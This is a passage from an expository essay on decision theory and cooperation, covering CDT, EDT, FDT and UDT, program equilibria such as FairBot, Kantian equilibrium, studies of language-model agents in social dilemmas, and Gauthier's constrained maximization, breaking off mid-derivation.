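UDT and the CDT agent that modifies itself can act differently in a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays. A CDT agent would have committed herself to paying only if the predictor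 was going to examine her afterwards. If it had already examined her, she would refuse to commit before the toss and refuse to pay after it.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, raises the worry that an updateless agent ignores what it learns. Suppose my prior was that I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but I have since tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that if I maximize utility according to my prior, I will choose avocado, which is plainly wrong. A defender of UDT replies in the comments that the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever I turn out to like, which means taking the hummus. Updating and not updating lead to different choices only when someone else's behavior depends on what the agent would do after seeing something.

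### Could the agent be the simulation?

A causal reasoner may have a reason to cooperate even after the opponent has read its code. Suppose the opponent predicts the agent's move by running its code, then plays the same move. The agent deliberates twice with the same inputs, once in the opponent's simulation and once in the real game, so it doesn't know which of the two it is in.

If it is the real player, cooperating costs it 1, as always. If it is the simulation, cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate, which is worth 3 to the real player. With even odds, and an agent that cares about the real player's payoff in either case, the gain from cooperating is

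½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 3/2 − 1/2 = 1

So CDT recommends cooperating. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's choice being evidence about anything. Defecting no longer dominates, because it is better only if the agent is real.

The gain of 1 is the causal effect of a single run. If both runs cooperate instead of defecting, the total gain is 2, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

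According to Cooper and colleagues, Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006 were among those who proposed that the agent in Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation. Neal defends the idea at length in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). His agent chooses between boxes while unsure whether she is made of flesh or is the simulation, and he finds that taking one box is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. The argument needs several assumptions.

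#### Whose payoff the simulation wants

If the simulated agent cares only about itself, it gains nothing by making the opponent cooperate. The sum is then ½ × 0 − ½ × 1 = −½, and CDT recommends defecting. Neal accepts this inference, but he thinks a simulation without sympathy for the real person would be bizarre, since their thoughts are nearly identical and neither can be sure which it is. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would apparently have no reason to care about her own future self.

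A critic can answer that this changes the agent's preferences instead of defending CDT. The prisoner's dilemma is supposed to be about selfish agents, and the deterministic twins discussed earlier each wanted money only for itself. Whether the assumption holds for a software agent may depend on how its designer wrote the goal. If the goal is to maximize the balance of a particular account, both runs have the same goal and the assumption holds automatically.

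#### Whether the agent could be the simulation

Neal assumes that an accurate simulation of a person would be conscious and have the same experiences as that person. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can infer from her own experiences that she is not a simulation. Neal notes that AI systems are much easier to duplicate than people, because digital computers are designed to allow copying. But he isn't sure that two identical runs would be two conscious beings rather than one, or that the right choice for an AI is the same as for a human. An AI agent might not have to settle the questions about consciousness to do the calculation, because it needs only a credence about whether its output will go to the game or to the opponent's program.

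The real agent must also have no information that the simulation lacks. If only the real agent has seen the opponent's move, it knows that it is real, and CDT again recommends defecting.

#### What the odds are

Even odds are natural if there is certain to be one simulation. But suppose the opponent runs the agent with probability 0.4, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose its own move. Judged in advance, a policy of cooperating gains 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe when it finds itself deliberating:

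- "Halfers" keep the probability of a simulation at 0.4 and split it evenly between the two runs, so the agent's credence that it is the simulation is 0.2. Cooperating then has a value of 3 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2, relative to defecting.
- "Thirders" count the expected number of runs, which is 1 real and 0.4 simulated. The credence is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and cooperating is better by about 0.14.

So a halfer CDT agent defects, and a thirder cooperates. More generally, if the opponent simulates with probability m, a thirder cooperates when m > 1/3, which is exactly when cooperating is the better policy to choose in advance. A halfer cooperates only when m > 1/2. The thirder's condition matches the earlier one for ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates with probability 1 − ε and gives its opponent a reason to cooperate when ε < 2/3.

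This agreement is an instance of a general result. As Cooper and colleagues explain, Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that was best in advance. (It may permit worse policies too.)

#### Opponents that don't run the agent

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to cases where nobody actually runs a simulation. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora's probability would be the same if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora also has to choose twice, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one.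 Dorothea can then treat her chance of being the real one as 1/7 and apply CDT.

Some assignment of beliefs provably makes CDT compatible with the best advance policy whenever the opponent's probabilities vary smoothly with the agent's. If the opponent's probabilities can jump suddenly, there are cases in which no reasonable assignment does so.

These beliefs are harder to defend when no simulation exists. Dorothea has to assign a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation that, as far as she knows, doesn't exist. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, whether or not it is literally a copy. This is close to the idea behind FDT, but they point out that FDT has the agent control both its own act and the prediction, whereas on their approach it controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

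Neal thinks FDT may be unnecessary if agents account for the possibility that they are simulations. If the predictor runs an accurate simulation, CDT recommends the same action as FDT. If the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, he thinks taking both boxes is correct, and he isn't sure that FDT recommends otherwise. He finds it hard to say whether any case lies in between. FairBot seems to be one. It searches for a proof about the agent without running it, and its prediction is certain to be right if arithmetic is sound. Since there is no simulation that the agent could be, CDT still recommends defecting unless the agent adopts beliefs like Dorothea's.

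### Paying for a benefit that is already settled

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is that it recommends giving up utility that the agent could have for certain. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the option that brings the most. The hitchhiker who pays in town violates this principle, and so does an agent that has worked out that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates for 2 instead of defecting for 3.

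In his deliberately harsher example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the bomb is in the left box. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if the agent's procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have predicted that and there would be no bomb.

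The defender of UDT who answered the sandwich example replies that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. Of the agents disposed to take the left box, all but one in a trillion trillion find no bomb there and save $100, while the exception burns to death. Judged by the prior, the disposition is good unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

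This reply explains why someone would want the disposition, but MacAskill can agree with all of it, because he is asking what to do once you can see the bomb.

Another commenter points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even under UDT she should pay the $100. Similarly, if a program's opponent checked only what the program does before learning the opponent's move, the program can, consistently with UDT, defect after learning that the opponent cooperated.

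In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the objection with a blackmail case. A man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and nobody will ever blackmail him again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

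Defenders of FDT often argue instead that their agents end up with more. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents whose opponents have already decided to cooperate, defectors get 3 and cooperators get 2. Among all agents whose opponents can predict them, cooperators get 2 and defectors get 0. He grants that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer choosing what to build, and that selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT in a world like ours, but he doesn't think this makes the individual acts rational. He adds that FDT could lose even the engineer's comparison if somebody set out to punish agents that use it. A commenter answers that somebody could do that to the followers of any theory, so it can't count against one in particular.

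The same commenter argues that with a perfect predictor, the cases in which CDT does better can't occur at all. Schwarz responds that his predictors are only very reliable. But the commenter has a point about FairBot, which is unexploitable, so no agent will ever collect the 3. A causal theorist can still say that the agent would have got 3 if it had defected, but the two programs together rule out that outcome. The same disagreement arises over deterministic twins, whose choices are linked by copying rather than by a proof.

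#### Judging acts and agents separately

MacAskill thinks a causal theorist can keep what is attractive in FDT by evaluating acts and agents separately. On his "global" version of CDT, defecting may be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of agent to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of agent one is. He sees no contradiction, because one verdict is about the act and the other is about the agent.

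Even if both sides agree about which agent to build, they give different practical advice about the Sunday reader. On Monday, a CDT agent has no causal reason to become a cooperator in that game, but an FDT agent cooperates anyway. With the Tuesday reader, both agents would arrange to cooperate, so the two sides disagree about little more than whether to call the act rational.

Schwarz prefers to change what agents want. If each player in the running example cares as much about the other's payoff as about her own, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2 against a cooperator, while against a defector they are worth 2 and 0. CDT then recommends cooperating, so no new theory is needed. But such an agent would also cooperate with DefectBot, and get −1 each time by the original payoffs. A desire to return cooperation would avoid this, just as the proud man in Schwarz's blackmail case refuses to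 pay because he would rather be ruined than submit. Schwarz also notes that FDT closely resembles a proposal about human dispositions in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

### Is "the same procedure" well defined?

FDT's recommendation depends on where else someone runs the agent's procedure or accurately predicts it. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and none whenever ours does. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". Their physical workings don't determine which interpretation is right. He argues that, in the same way, whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's outputs.

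He also thinks that most predictors wouldn't need to run anything like the agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor might only ask where people are from. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, even though the usual argument for taking one doesn't depend on how the predictor works. In a series of predictors ranging from one that relies on nationality to one that runs a full simulation, FDT's recommendation must change abruptly at some point, perhaps because of a tiny physical difference.

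Exchanging source code makes part of this easier. The rules of the game fix what counts as cooperating and defecting, so nobody has to interpret the outputs. FairBot's search concerns the agent's own source code, so it is clear which procedure FairBot is predicting. If an opponent only resembles the agent, or guesses from a few features of its code, the case is as unclear as that of the predictor who asks about nationality.

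The harder problem is that an FDT agent must suppose something mathematically false to consider an action it won't take. This is because a deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. Schwarz objects that we have no good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if a procedure that actually returns "cooperate" returned "defect", FairBot would both defect and cooperate. The spurious proofs in the previous section show the same difficulty inside a program.

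In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) set out functional decision theory. They call the non-causal link between two implementations of the same function "subjunctive dependence", but naming the link doesn't provide a method for working out what depends on what.

Schwarz also worries about how much an agent must suppose under FDT. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children. But his decision has no effect on his father, and a follower of CDT in his place would have a much better life.

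The defender of UDT replies to MacAskill that FDT was left vague partly on purpose, to cover a family of theories, and that UDT is more definite. In a game with one player, a list of possible observations and a prior over chance events, "the policy with the highest expected utility" has a clear meaning and doesn't require assuming false mathematics. The defender adds that other theories also have trouble here. EDT, for example, has serious problems when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions.

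But the commenter concedes that this clear version of UDT doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. The prisoner's dilemma with exchanged source code has both. If the opponent is FairBot, the agent can treat it as part of the environment, which leaves only one player. The agent still has to work out what FairBot would prove about each policy the agent might adopt, even though the agent's code produces only one of them.

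## When the programmers' choices are correlated

The causal argument for conditional programs left open how the opposing programmer chooses. Suppose the two programmers are twins who reason in exactly the same way about what to submit. A programmer's choice still affects what her twin's program does, but it is only evidence about which program her twin submits. The programmers therefore face the twin dilemma again, with programs in place of actions.

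### Twins who choose among three programs

Suppose a programmer can submit DefectBot, FairBot or CooperateBot. She assigns probability 0.8 to her opponent having submitted CooperateBot, 0.1 to FairBot and 0.1 to DefectBot.

| Program submitted | Against CooperateBot (0.8) | Against FairBot (0.1) | Against DefectBot (0.1) | Value under CDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
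| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.7 |

CDT recommends DefectBot, because her credence in CooperateBot is more than twice her credence in FairBot. If her twin has the same credences, they both submit DefectBot and get 0. They have also misjudged each other, since each gave the other only a 0.1 chance of submitting DefectBot.

Under EDT, she takes the likeness into account. Let p be the probability that her opponent's reasoning matches hers and leads to the same program, whichever she chooses. Otherwise the opponent's choice follows the credences above. Then

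EU(FairBot) = 2p + 1.8(1 − p) = 1.8 + 0.2p

EU(DefectBot) = 0 × p + 2.4(1 − p) = 2.4 − 2.4p

EU(CooperateBot) = 2p + 1.7(1 − p) = 1.7 + 0.3p

FairBot is better than DefectBot when 2.6p > 0.6, which means p > 3/13 (about 0.23), and better than CooperateBot for every p below 1. FDT gives the same results if p is the probability that the opponent runs the same decision procedure.

With bare actions, the cutoff on the same assumptions was 1/3, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does. Submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot lowers the payoff by 1 only against CooperateBot, so a weaker correlation is enough to justify it. At p = 1, FairBot and CooperateBot both have an expected payoff of 2. Exact twins who reason evidentially could therefore cooperate without reading any code, and reading it protects them only if they are less alike than they thought.

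The causal twins do badly partly because they have so few programs to choose from. If they could also submit PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot but cooperates with FairBot and with itself, its value under CDT would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.6. They would both submit it and get 2 each, although neither gave any weight to the correlation. (This assumes that PrudentBot's proof searches have no length limit.)

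### Causal twins who revise their beliefs

When a follower of CDT notices that she favors DefectBot, she has evidence that her twin favors it too, so she should raise her initial credence that her twin will submit it. CDT allows this, as long as the probability she gives to her twin's submission doesn't depend on which program she submits.

This kind of revision can change the recommendation here, although it made no difference in the bare dilemma, where defecting is better by 1 at every credence. Let c, f and d be her credences in CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot. As before, DefectBot is better than FairBot only when c > 2f. As she raises d, she must lower c or f, and the recommendation depends on which she lowers.

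Suppose she always moves credence from the program with the lowest expected payoff to the one with the highest. At first she moves it from CooperateBot to DefectBot. When her credences reach 0.2 for CooperateBot, 0.1 for FairBot and 0.7 for DefectBot, FairBot and DefectBot both have an expected payoff of 0.6. Any further move away from CooperateBot makes FairBot the best program, so she then moves credence to FairBot until she is certain that her twin will submit it. They both submit FairBot and get 2 each.

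Suppose she lowers c and f in proportion. CooperateBot is then still eight times as likely as FairBot, so DefectBot still has the highest expected payoff, and she and her twin both submit it and get 0. If she instead immediately becomes certain that her twin will submit DefectBot, DefectBot and FairBot are both worth 0, and CDT permits either.

CDT specifies how she should value programs given her credences, but not which of these ways of revising those credences is right. She has some reason to lower c faster than f. FairBot is better than CooperateBot whenever there is any chance of meeting DefectBot, so a programmer who expects her opponent to reason well should rule out CooperateBot first.

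### Sustaining cooperation and selecting it

Under CDT, twins have several equilibria, just as strangers do. If each twin expects the other to submit FairBot, both can rationally submit it, and the same is true of DefectBot. Programs that read code make cooperation stable for causal reasoners, but something else has to determine which equilibrium they reach.

A programmer who reasons from correlation and has an exact twin considers only the outcomes in which both submit the same program. She compares 2 for a pair of FairBots with 0 for a pair of DefectBots, and chooses FairBot. She can also solve CliqueBot's problem of matching texts. If there are 100 equally likely ways to write CliqueBot, strangers will probably write different ones, but exact twins will write the same one. A follower of CDT can use this fact too. If she is about to submit a particular version and thinks her twin is about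 to submit the same one, then under CDT that version is worth 2 and every other program is worth no more than 0.

However, correlated reasoning doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. At p = 1, a programmer who reasons this way rates CooperateBot as highly as FairBot, but if both programmers submit CooperateBot, either could gain 1 by switching to DefectBot. The programmers could also select a good equilibrium without correlated reasoning, by talking beforehand and agreeing on a program.

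### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer has proposed a rule that selects the same outcome as superrationality for a different reason. His players ask which action would be best if everyone took it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, defines a Kantian equilibrium as a combination of actions x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every player i and every change r,

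Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(φ(r, x₁), …, φ(r, xₙ))

Here Vᵢ is player i's payoff, and φ(r, x) is what action x becomes after the change r. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would gain if everyone made the same change, whereas a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone. Mutual cooperation is a Kantian equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because if both players switched to defecting, each player's payoff would fall from 2 to 0.

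Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect the others to reason as they do. Roemer's players need no such expectation, because they treat the question "what if everyone did this?" as a moral test, loosely inspired by Immanuel Kant. The philosopher Jon Elster has objected that such people act as if they controlled choices they can't influence, which he calls magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and that the consequences are worth understanding whether or not the reasoning is sound.

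People may also be only partly Kantian. The economists Alger and Weibull describe an agent who gives weight k to the payoff she would get if everyone acted as she does, and weight 1 − k to her actual payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs, cooperating lowers her actual payoff by 1 and raises the Kantian one by 2, so she cooperates when 2k > 1 − k, or k > 1/3. This contradicts Istrate's view that she behaves selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma unless k is 1. The cutoff of 1/3 also applies to a follower of FDT whose opponent is a copy with probability k.

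#### Why Kantian players might need programs

In some games, the players do best if they take different actions. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", each of 20 people may send in their name, and somebody wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives. If all 20 do the same thing, nobody wins. If they all send their names with the same probability, the best probability is 1/20, which gives each of them a chance of about 0.019 of winning.

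They can do better by sharing a program. In Istrate's solution, each copy of the program picks a random whole number and sends it to the others, and the sum determines whose name goes in. Exactly one name always arrives, so each person's chance is 0.05. All 20 follow the same rule but act differently.

Istrate therefore defines a more general "Kantian program equilibrium", in which all the players run the same program. This program must lead only to outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. There must also be no other shared program that meets this condition and is better for some players and at least as good for the rest. The definition covers only games with a certain kind of symmetry.

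Code reading matters less here than in Tennenholtz's version, because the definition never considers a player who deviates alone. But Istrate notes that a Kantian player can protect herself by reading the other programs and following the common one only if everyone else has submitted it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kantian reasoning would select mutual cooperation, and this test, which is also CliqueBot's, would then give selfish players a causal reason not to defect.

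Kantian players can still fail to coordinate if several actions are equally good. Istrate proves that two players who choose at random among r equally good Kantian actions may get as little as 1/r of the best payoff. For example, players who pick at random among the 100 versions of CliqueBot expect 0.02 each instead of 2. Istrate doubts that a general definition of Kantian equilibrium would be useful in practice, partly because it isn't clear whether the players' programs must be identical in wording or only in what they do.

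### A tournament of written strategies

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short texts that a language model reads and applies. In each round, one player is the dictator and either shares 60 units equally with the recipient or takes them all. The model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) receives both players' texts and determines what the dictator's text implies for this recipient. A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43.

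Every pair of strategies meets twice, with the roles reversed the second time. Over the two rounds, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer gets 3.43. These payoffs make the two rounds together a prisoner's dilemma.

Glass entered nine strategies, including these five:

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- |
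| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation Coalition** | Share with cooperators, but not with those who always share | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Chivalry were the only strategies that no other strategy weakly dominated. Chivalry and Cooperation Coalition took from each other because they treat Generous differently. When Glass had two other models repeat the judging, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78.

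Two copies of Mirror raise the same puzzle as two FairBots, since each will share if the other will. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots share, but Mirror's text is consistent with both mutual sharing and mutual taking. Claude decided that Mirrors share with each other, reasoning that the strategy is cooperative, like tit-for-tat. Cooperation here depends on how the model interprets the author's intention.

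#### How the authors choose

If everyone submits Selfish, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Glass points out that an author who assigns some probability to every strategy in the pool would not submit Selfish, because Cooperation Coalition, which resembles PrudentBot, weakly dominates it. So a little uncertainty rules out everyone taking here, even without any correlation between authors. But as with CliqueBot and DefectBot, the dominance depends on which strategies are in the pool.

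Glass also models how authors might arrive at their beliefs. Each starts with credences about which strategies the others will submit, works out how well each strategy would do against that mixture, and then sets

new credence in a strategy ∝ e^(β × its expected payoff)

The process repeats until the credences stop changing. A higher β moves credence more sharply toward the strategies that do best.

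In the worked example with three programs and β = 5, the first step raises the programmer's credence in DefectBot from 0.1 to about 0.93. Her credence is then 0.05 in FairBot and 0.03 in CooperateBot, so FairBot is worth 0.15 and DefectBot 0.08. The second step raises her credence in FairBot to 0.58. This rule leads causal twins away from DefectBot because it lowers their credence in CooperateBot faster than their credence in FairBot.

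With β = 20 and authors who care only about their own payoffs, Glass found two stable outcomes for the nine strategies. In one, Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Conditional Cooperator each make up a third of the field. In the other, Mirror and Chivalry do well, and Generous survives because Chivalry protects it. In both outcomes, players almost always share. About 80% of 2,000 random starting points led to the first outcome and the rest to the second.

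#### Single authors and a bloc

Glass next considered a population in which 40% of programmers care about their own payoffs, 20% about total welfare, and 40% about both equally. In one analysis, each programmer chose the best response to the expected field, taking everyone else's submissions as given, as CDT recommends. All three kinds of programmer settled on Mirror, Conditional Cooperator and Cooperation Coalition.

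In the other analysis, the authors who care about total welfare choose as a bloc. Because they reason alike and follow FDT, each asks what authors like her should submit. Glass assigned the whole bloc one strategy at a time, let the other authors respond, and ranked the strategies by the resulting welfare. Cooperation Coalition came first whether the bloc was 5% or 50% of the population, and Chivalry and Mirror did almost as well. Generous came eighth out of nine because selfish authors responded with strategies that exploit it.

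Glass concludes that the best way to be altruistic is to share conditionally, whichever decision theory authors use. The two analyses differed on Conditional Cooperator, which did worse as the bloc grew because selfish authors responded by submitting Chivalry, a program that takes from it. The bloc's members wanted to maximize total welfare, so their results don't directly show what selfish twins would gain by choosing jointly. Selfish authors had already reached almost full cooperation by choosing individually, so choosing jointly could add little.

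Glass also says that the game rewards functional over causal decision theory, because a dictator who judged each decision by its effects would always take. But the authors make the decisions in this game. The dictators don't decide anything, since the language model applies their texts for them. An author who submits Mirror instead of Selfish causes other dictators to share with her, and Glass's analysis of single authors relies on this effect.

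### Embedded equilibrium

Google researchers have proposed a definition of equilibrium in which agents treat their own choices as evidence. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models, such as large language models, consistently settle on cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally. The researchers attribute this to the agents predicting their own actions along with everything else. If an agent thinks its partner behaves as it does, deciding to cooperate leads it to predict that the partner will cooperate too.

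The same group worked out much of the mathematics a year earlier in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts two kinds of agent that learn by updating probabilities. A "decoupled" agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, so its own actions are evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what the other agents in that universe are doing. This makes it reason as EDT recommends.

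In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with credence α that it is, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a range of possible policies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this range would have produced the moves so far. Since the agents' moves have matched in every round, each one's credence that the other is a copy is now

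α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Suppose α is 0.1, and each round of defection halves m. The credence rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31 and 0.47 over the first three rounds. With the running payoffs, an agent that reasons this way cooperates once the credence passes 1/3, so both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is too low, or too many of the possible policies always defect, the credence never passes 1/3 and they defect forever.

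The equilibrium they reach therefore depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high value because simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, and the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents.

#### What would happen if the agent defected?

An agent that always cooperates never observes what would happen if it defected, so a definition of equilibrium has to specify this. The definition of Nash equilibrium assumes that if one agent changed its policy, the others' policies would stay the same. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents share a probability distribution over universes that reflects how their policies depend on one another. If two agents are sure to act alike, an agent that considers defecting infers that it would be in a universe where both defect. It would get 0 there, compared with 2 if both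 cooperate, so it cooperates. Mutual cooperation in the twin dilemma is therefore an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

A weaker version of the concept lets each agent have its own beliefs about what would happen, as long as nothing it observes contradicts them. This version rules out very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also uncertain about their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent convinced that changing its behavior would be a disaster will never change it, and so will never find out if it is wrong.

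They also describe a decoupled agent that learns to cooperate with its copy because it is mistaken about causation. It gives some credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. After enough matching moves, it cooperates because it believes this makes the other agent cooperate. In the repeated game this belief is false, because the players move simultaneously. A programmer who submits FairBot has a similar belief about the opponent's program, but her belief can be true.

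#### Do language models use similarity this way?

The evidence about current models is mixed. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Kimi likewise learned to defect against its copies. Meulemans and colleagues' agents used their predictions to plan, so they may have cooperated because of that planning rather than a general tendency in such models.

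*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested how models respond to a score of their similarity to another agent. The models differed drastically in their responses, and the dataset used to produce the score made little or no difference. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated themselves as highly similar to that model.

A model with this bias would overestimate p. In the bare dilemma, it might then cooperate with an opponent that defects, and get −1. If it could submit a program, the same mistake might lead it to choose FairBot over DefectBot, which lowers its payoff only if the opponent is CooperateBot.

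## Dispositions that others can partly see: Gauthier's constrained maximization

People can rarely hand a decision over to a program, but they can sometimes tell whether someone is disposed to cooperate, and may cooperate only with those who will cooperate in return. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that this gives a self-interested person a reason to become cooperative, even if she will face only one prisoner's dilemma in her life.

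Gauthier had once thought that no such argument could succeed. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture from the years when he was writing the book, Gauthier (1983) recalls reading out a paper on self-interest and morality, probably in 1965, that got lost in "a labyrinth of words". Afterwards the philosopher Howard Sobel sketched a payoff table and told him he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. Two years later Gauthier still held that someone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral can't have one. By 1983 he thought he had found such a reason, and Sobel became one of the critics of his argument.

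### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever gets him the most, given what he expects the others to do, so he always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her, if the arrangement benefits her and is close to fair. Otherwise, she behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

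The fairness condition protects her in bargaining, because others would offer very little to someone known to accept any deal that beats mutual defection. It makes no difference in the running example, which has only one plausible way to cooperate.

Gauthier first considers an argument, which he rejects, that straightforward maximizers do better than constrained maximizers. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. Both types get 0 against straightforward maximizers. Against a constrained maximizer, a straightforward maximizer gets 3 by exploiting them, while another constrained maximizer gets 2. Straightforward maximizers therefore average 3r and constrained maximizers 2r.

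This argument assumes that constrained maximizers would cooperate with the straightforward maximizer, which they would do only if they couldn't tell he was one. Gauthier calls people opaque if others can't see their dispositions at all, and transparent if others always can. Among transparent people, a straightforward maximizer gets 0 from everyone, while a constrained maximizer still averages 2r, so her disposition is better whenever anyone else shares it. McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that she does better because she gets into better situations, not because she chooses more profitably than he does in any given situation.

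Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on reputation, since nobody needs to remember what the agent did, and it also differs from the argument about copies. Gauthier points out that egoists can do badly as a group even if none of them makes a mistake, so he has to show that each would do better individually by changing disposition. Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, contrasts Gauthier's argument with Lawrence Davis's argument from symmetry, where the players' choices are supposed to depend on one another simply because they are equally rational. In Gauthier's argument, other people respond to a disposition because they detect it.

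With more than two players, transparency doesn't always exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes a three-person dilemma in which Row and Column are constrained maximizers and Level is a straightforward maximizer. Row gets 3 if he and Column cooperate while Level defects, and 2 if all three defect. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alongside two defectors, so Column would defect too and Row's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Row should therefore remain a constrained maximizer, even though Level benefits without contributing. Gauthier had claimed that if an arrangement failed to exclude such people, there would be no benefits to share.

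### When others can only partly tell

Gauthier calls real people translucent, rather than opaque or transparent, because others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Constrained maximizers will therefore sometimes fail to recognize each other and sometimes trust the wrong person.

Gauthier's calculation uses a scale on which exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual defection is worth u′ and mutual cooperation u″, with u″ greater than u′. Adding 1 to each of the payoffs in the running example and dividing by 4 puts them on this scale, with u′ = 1/4 and u″ = 3/4.

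Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer will trust him and be exploited. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, Esmaeili (2021) quotes the resulting formulas from an article that Gauthier drew from the same chapter of his book.

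Each person can count on u′ unless something better or worse happens. A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ if she meets another one (probability r) and they cooperate (probability p). She loses u′ if she meets a straightforward maximizer (probability 1 − r) and he exploits her (probability q). So

EU(constrained) = u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u′ if he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her:

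EU(straightforward) = u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained disposition has the higher expected payoff when

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

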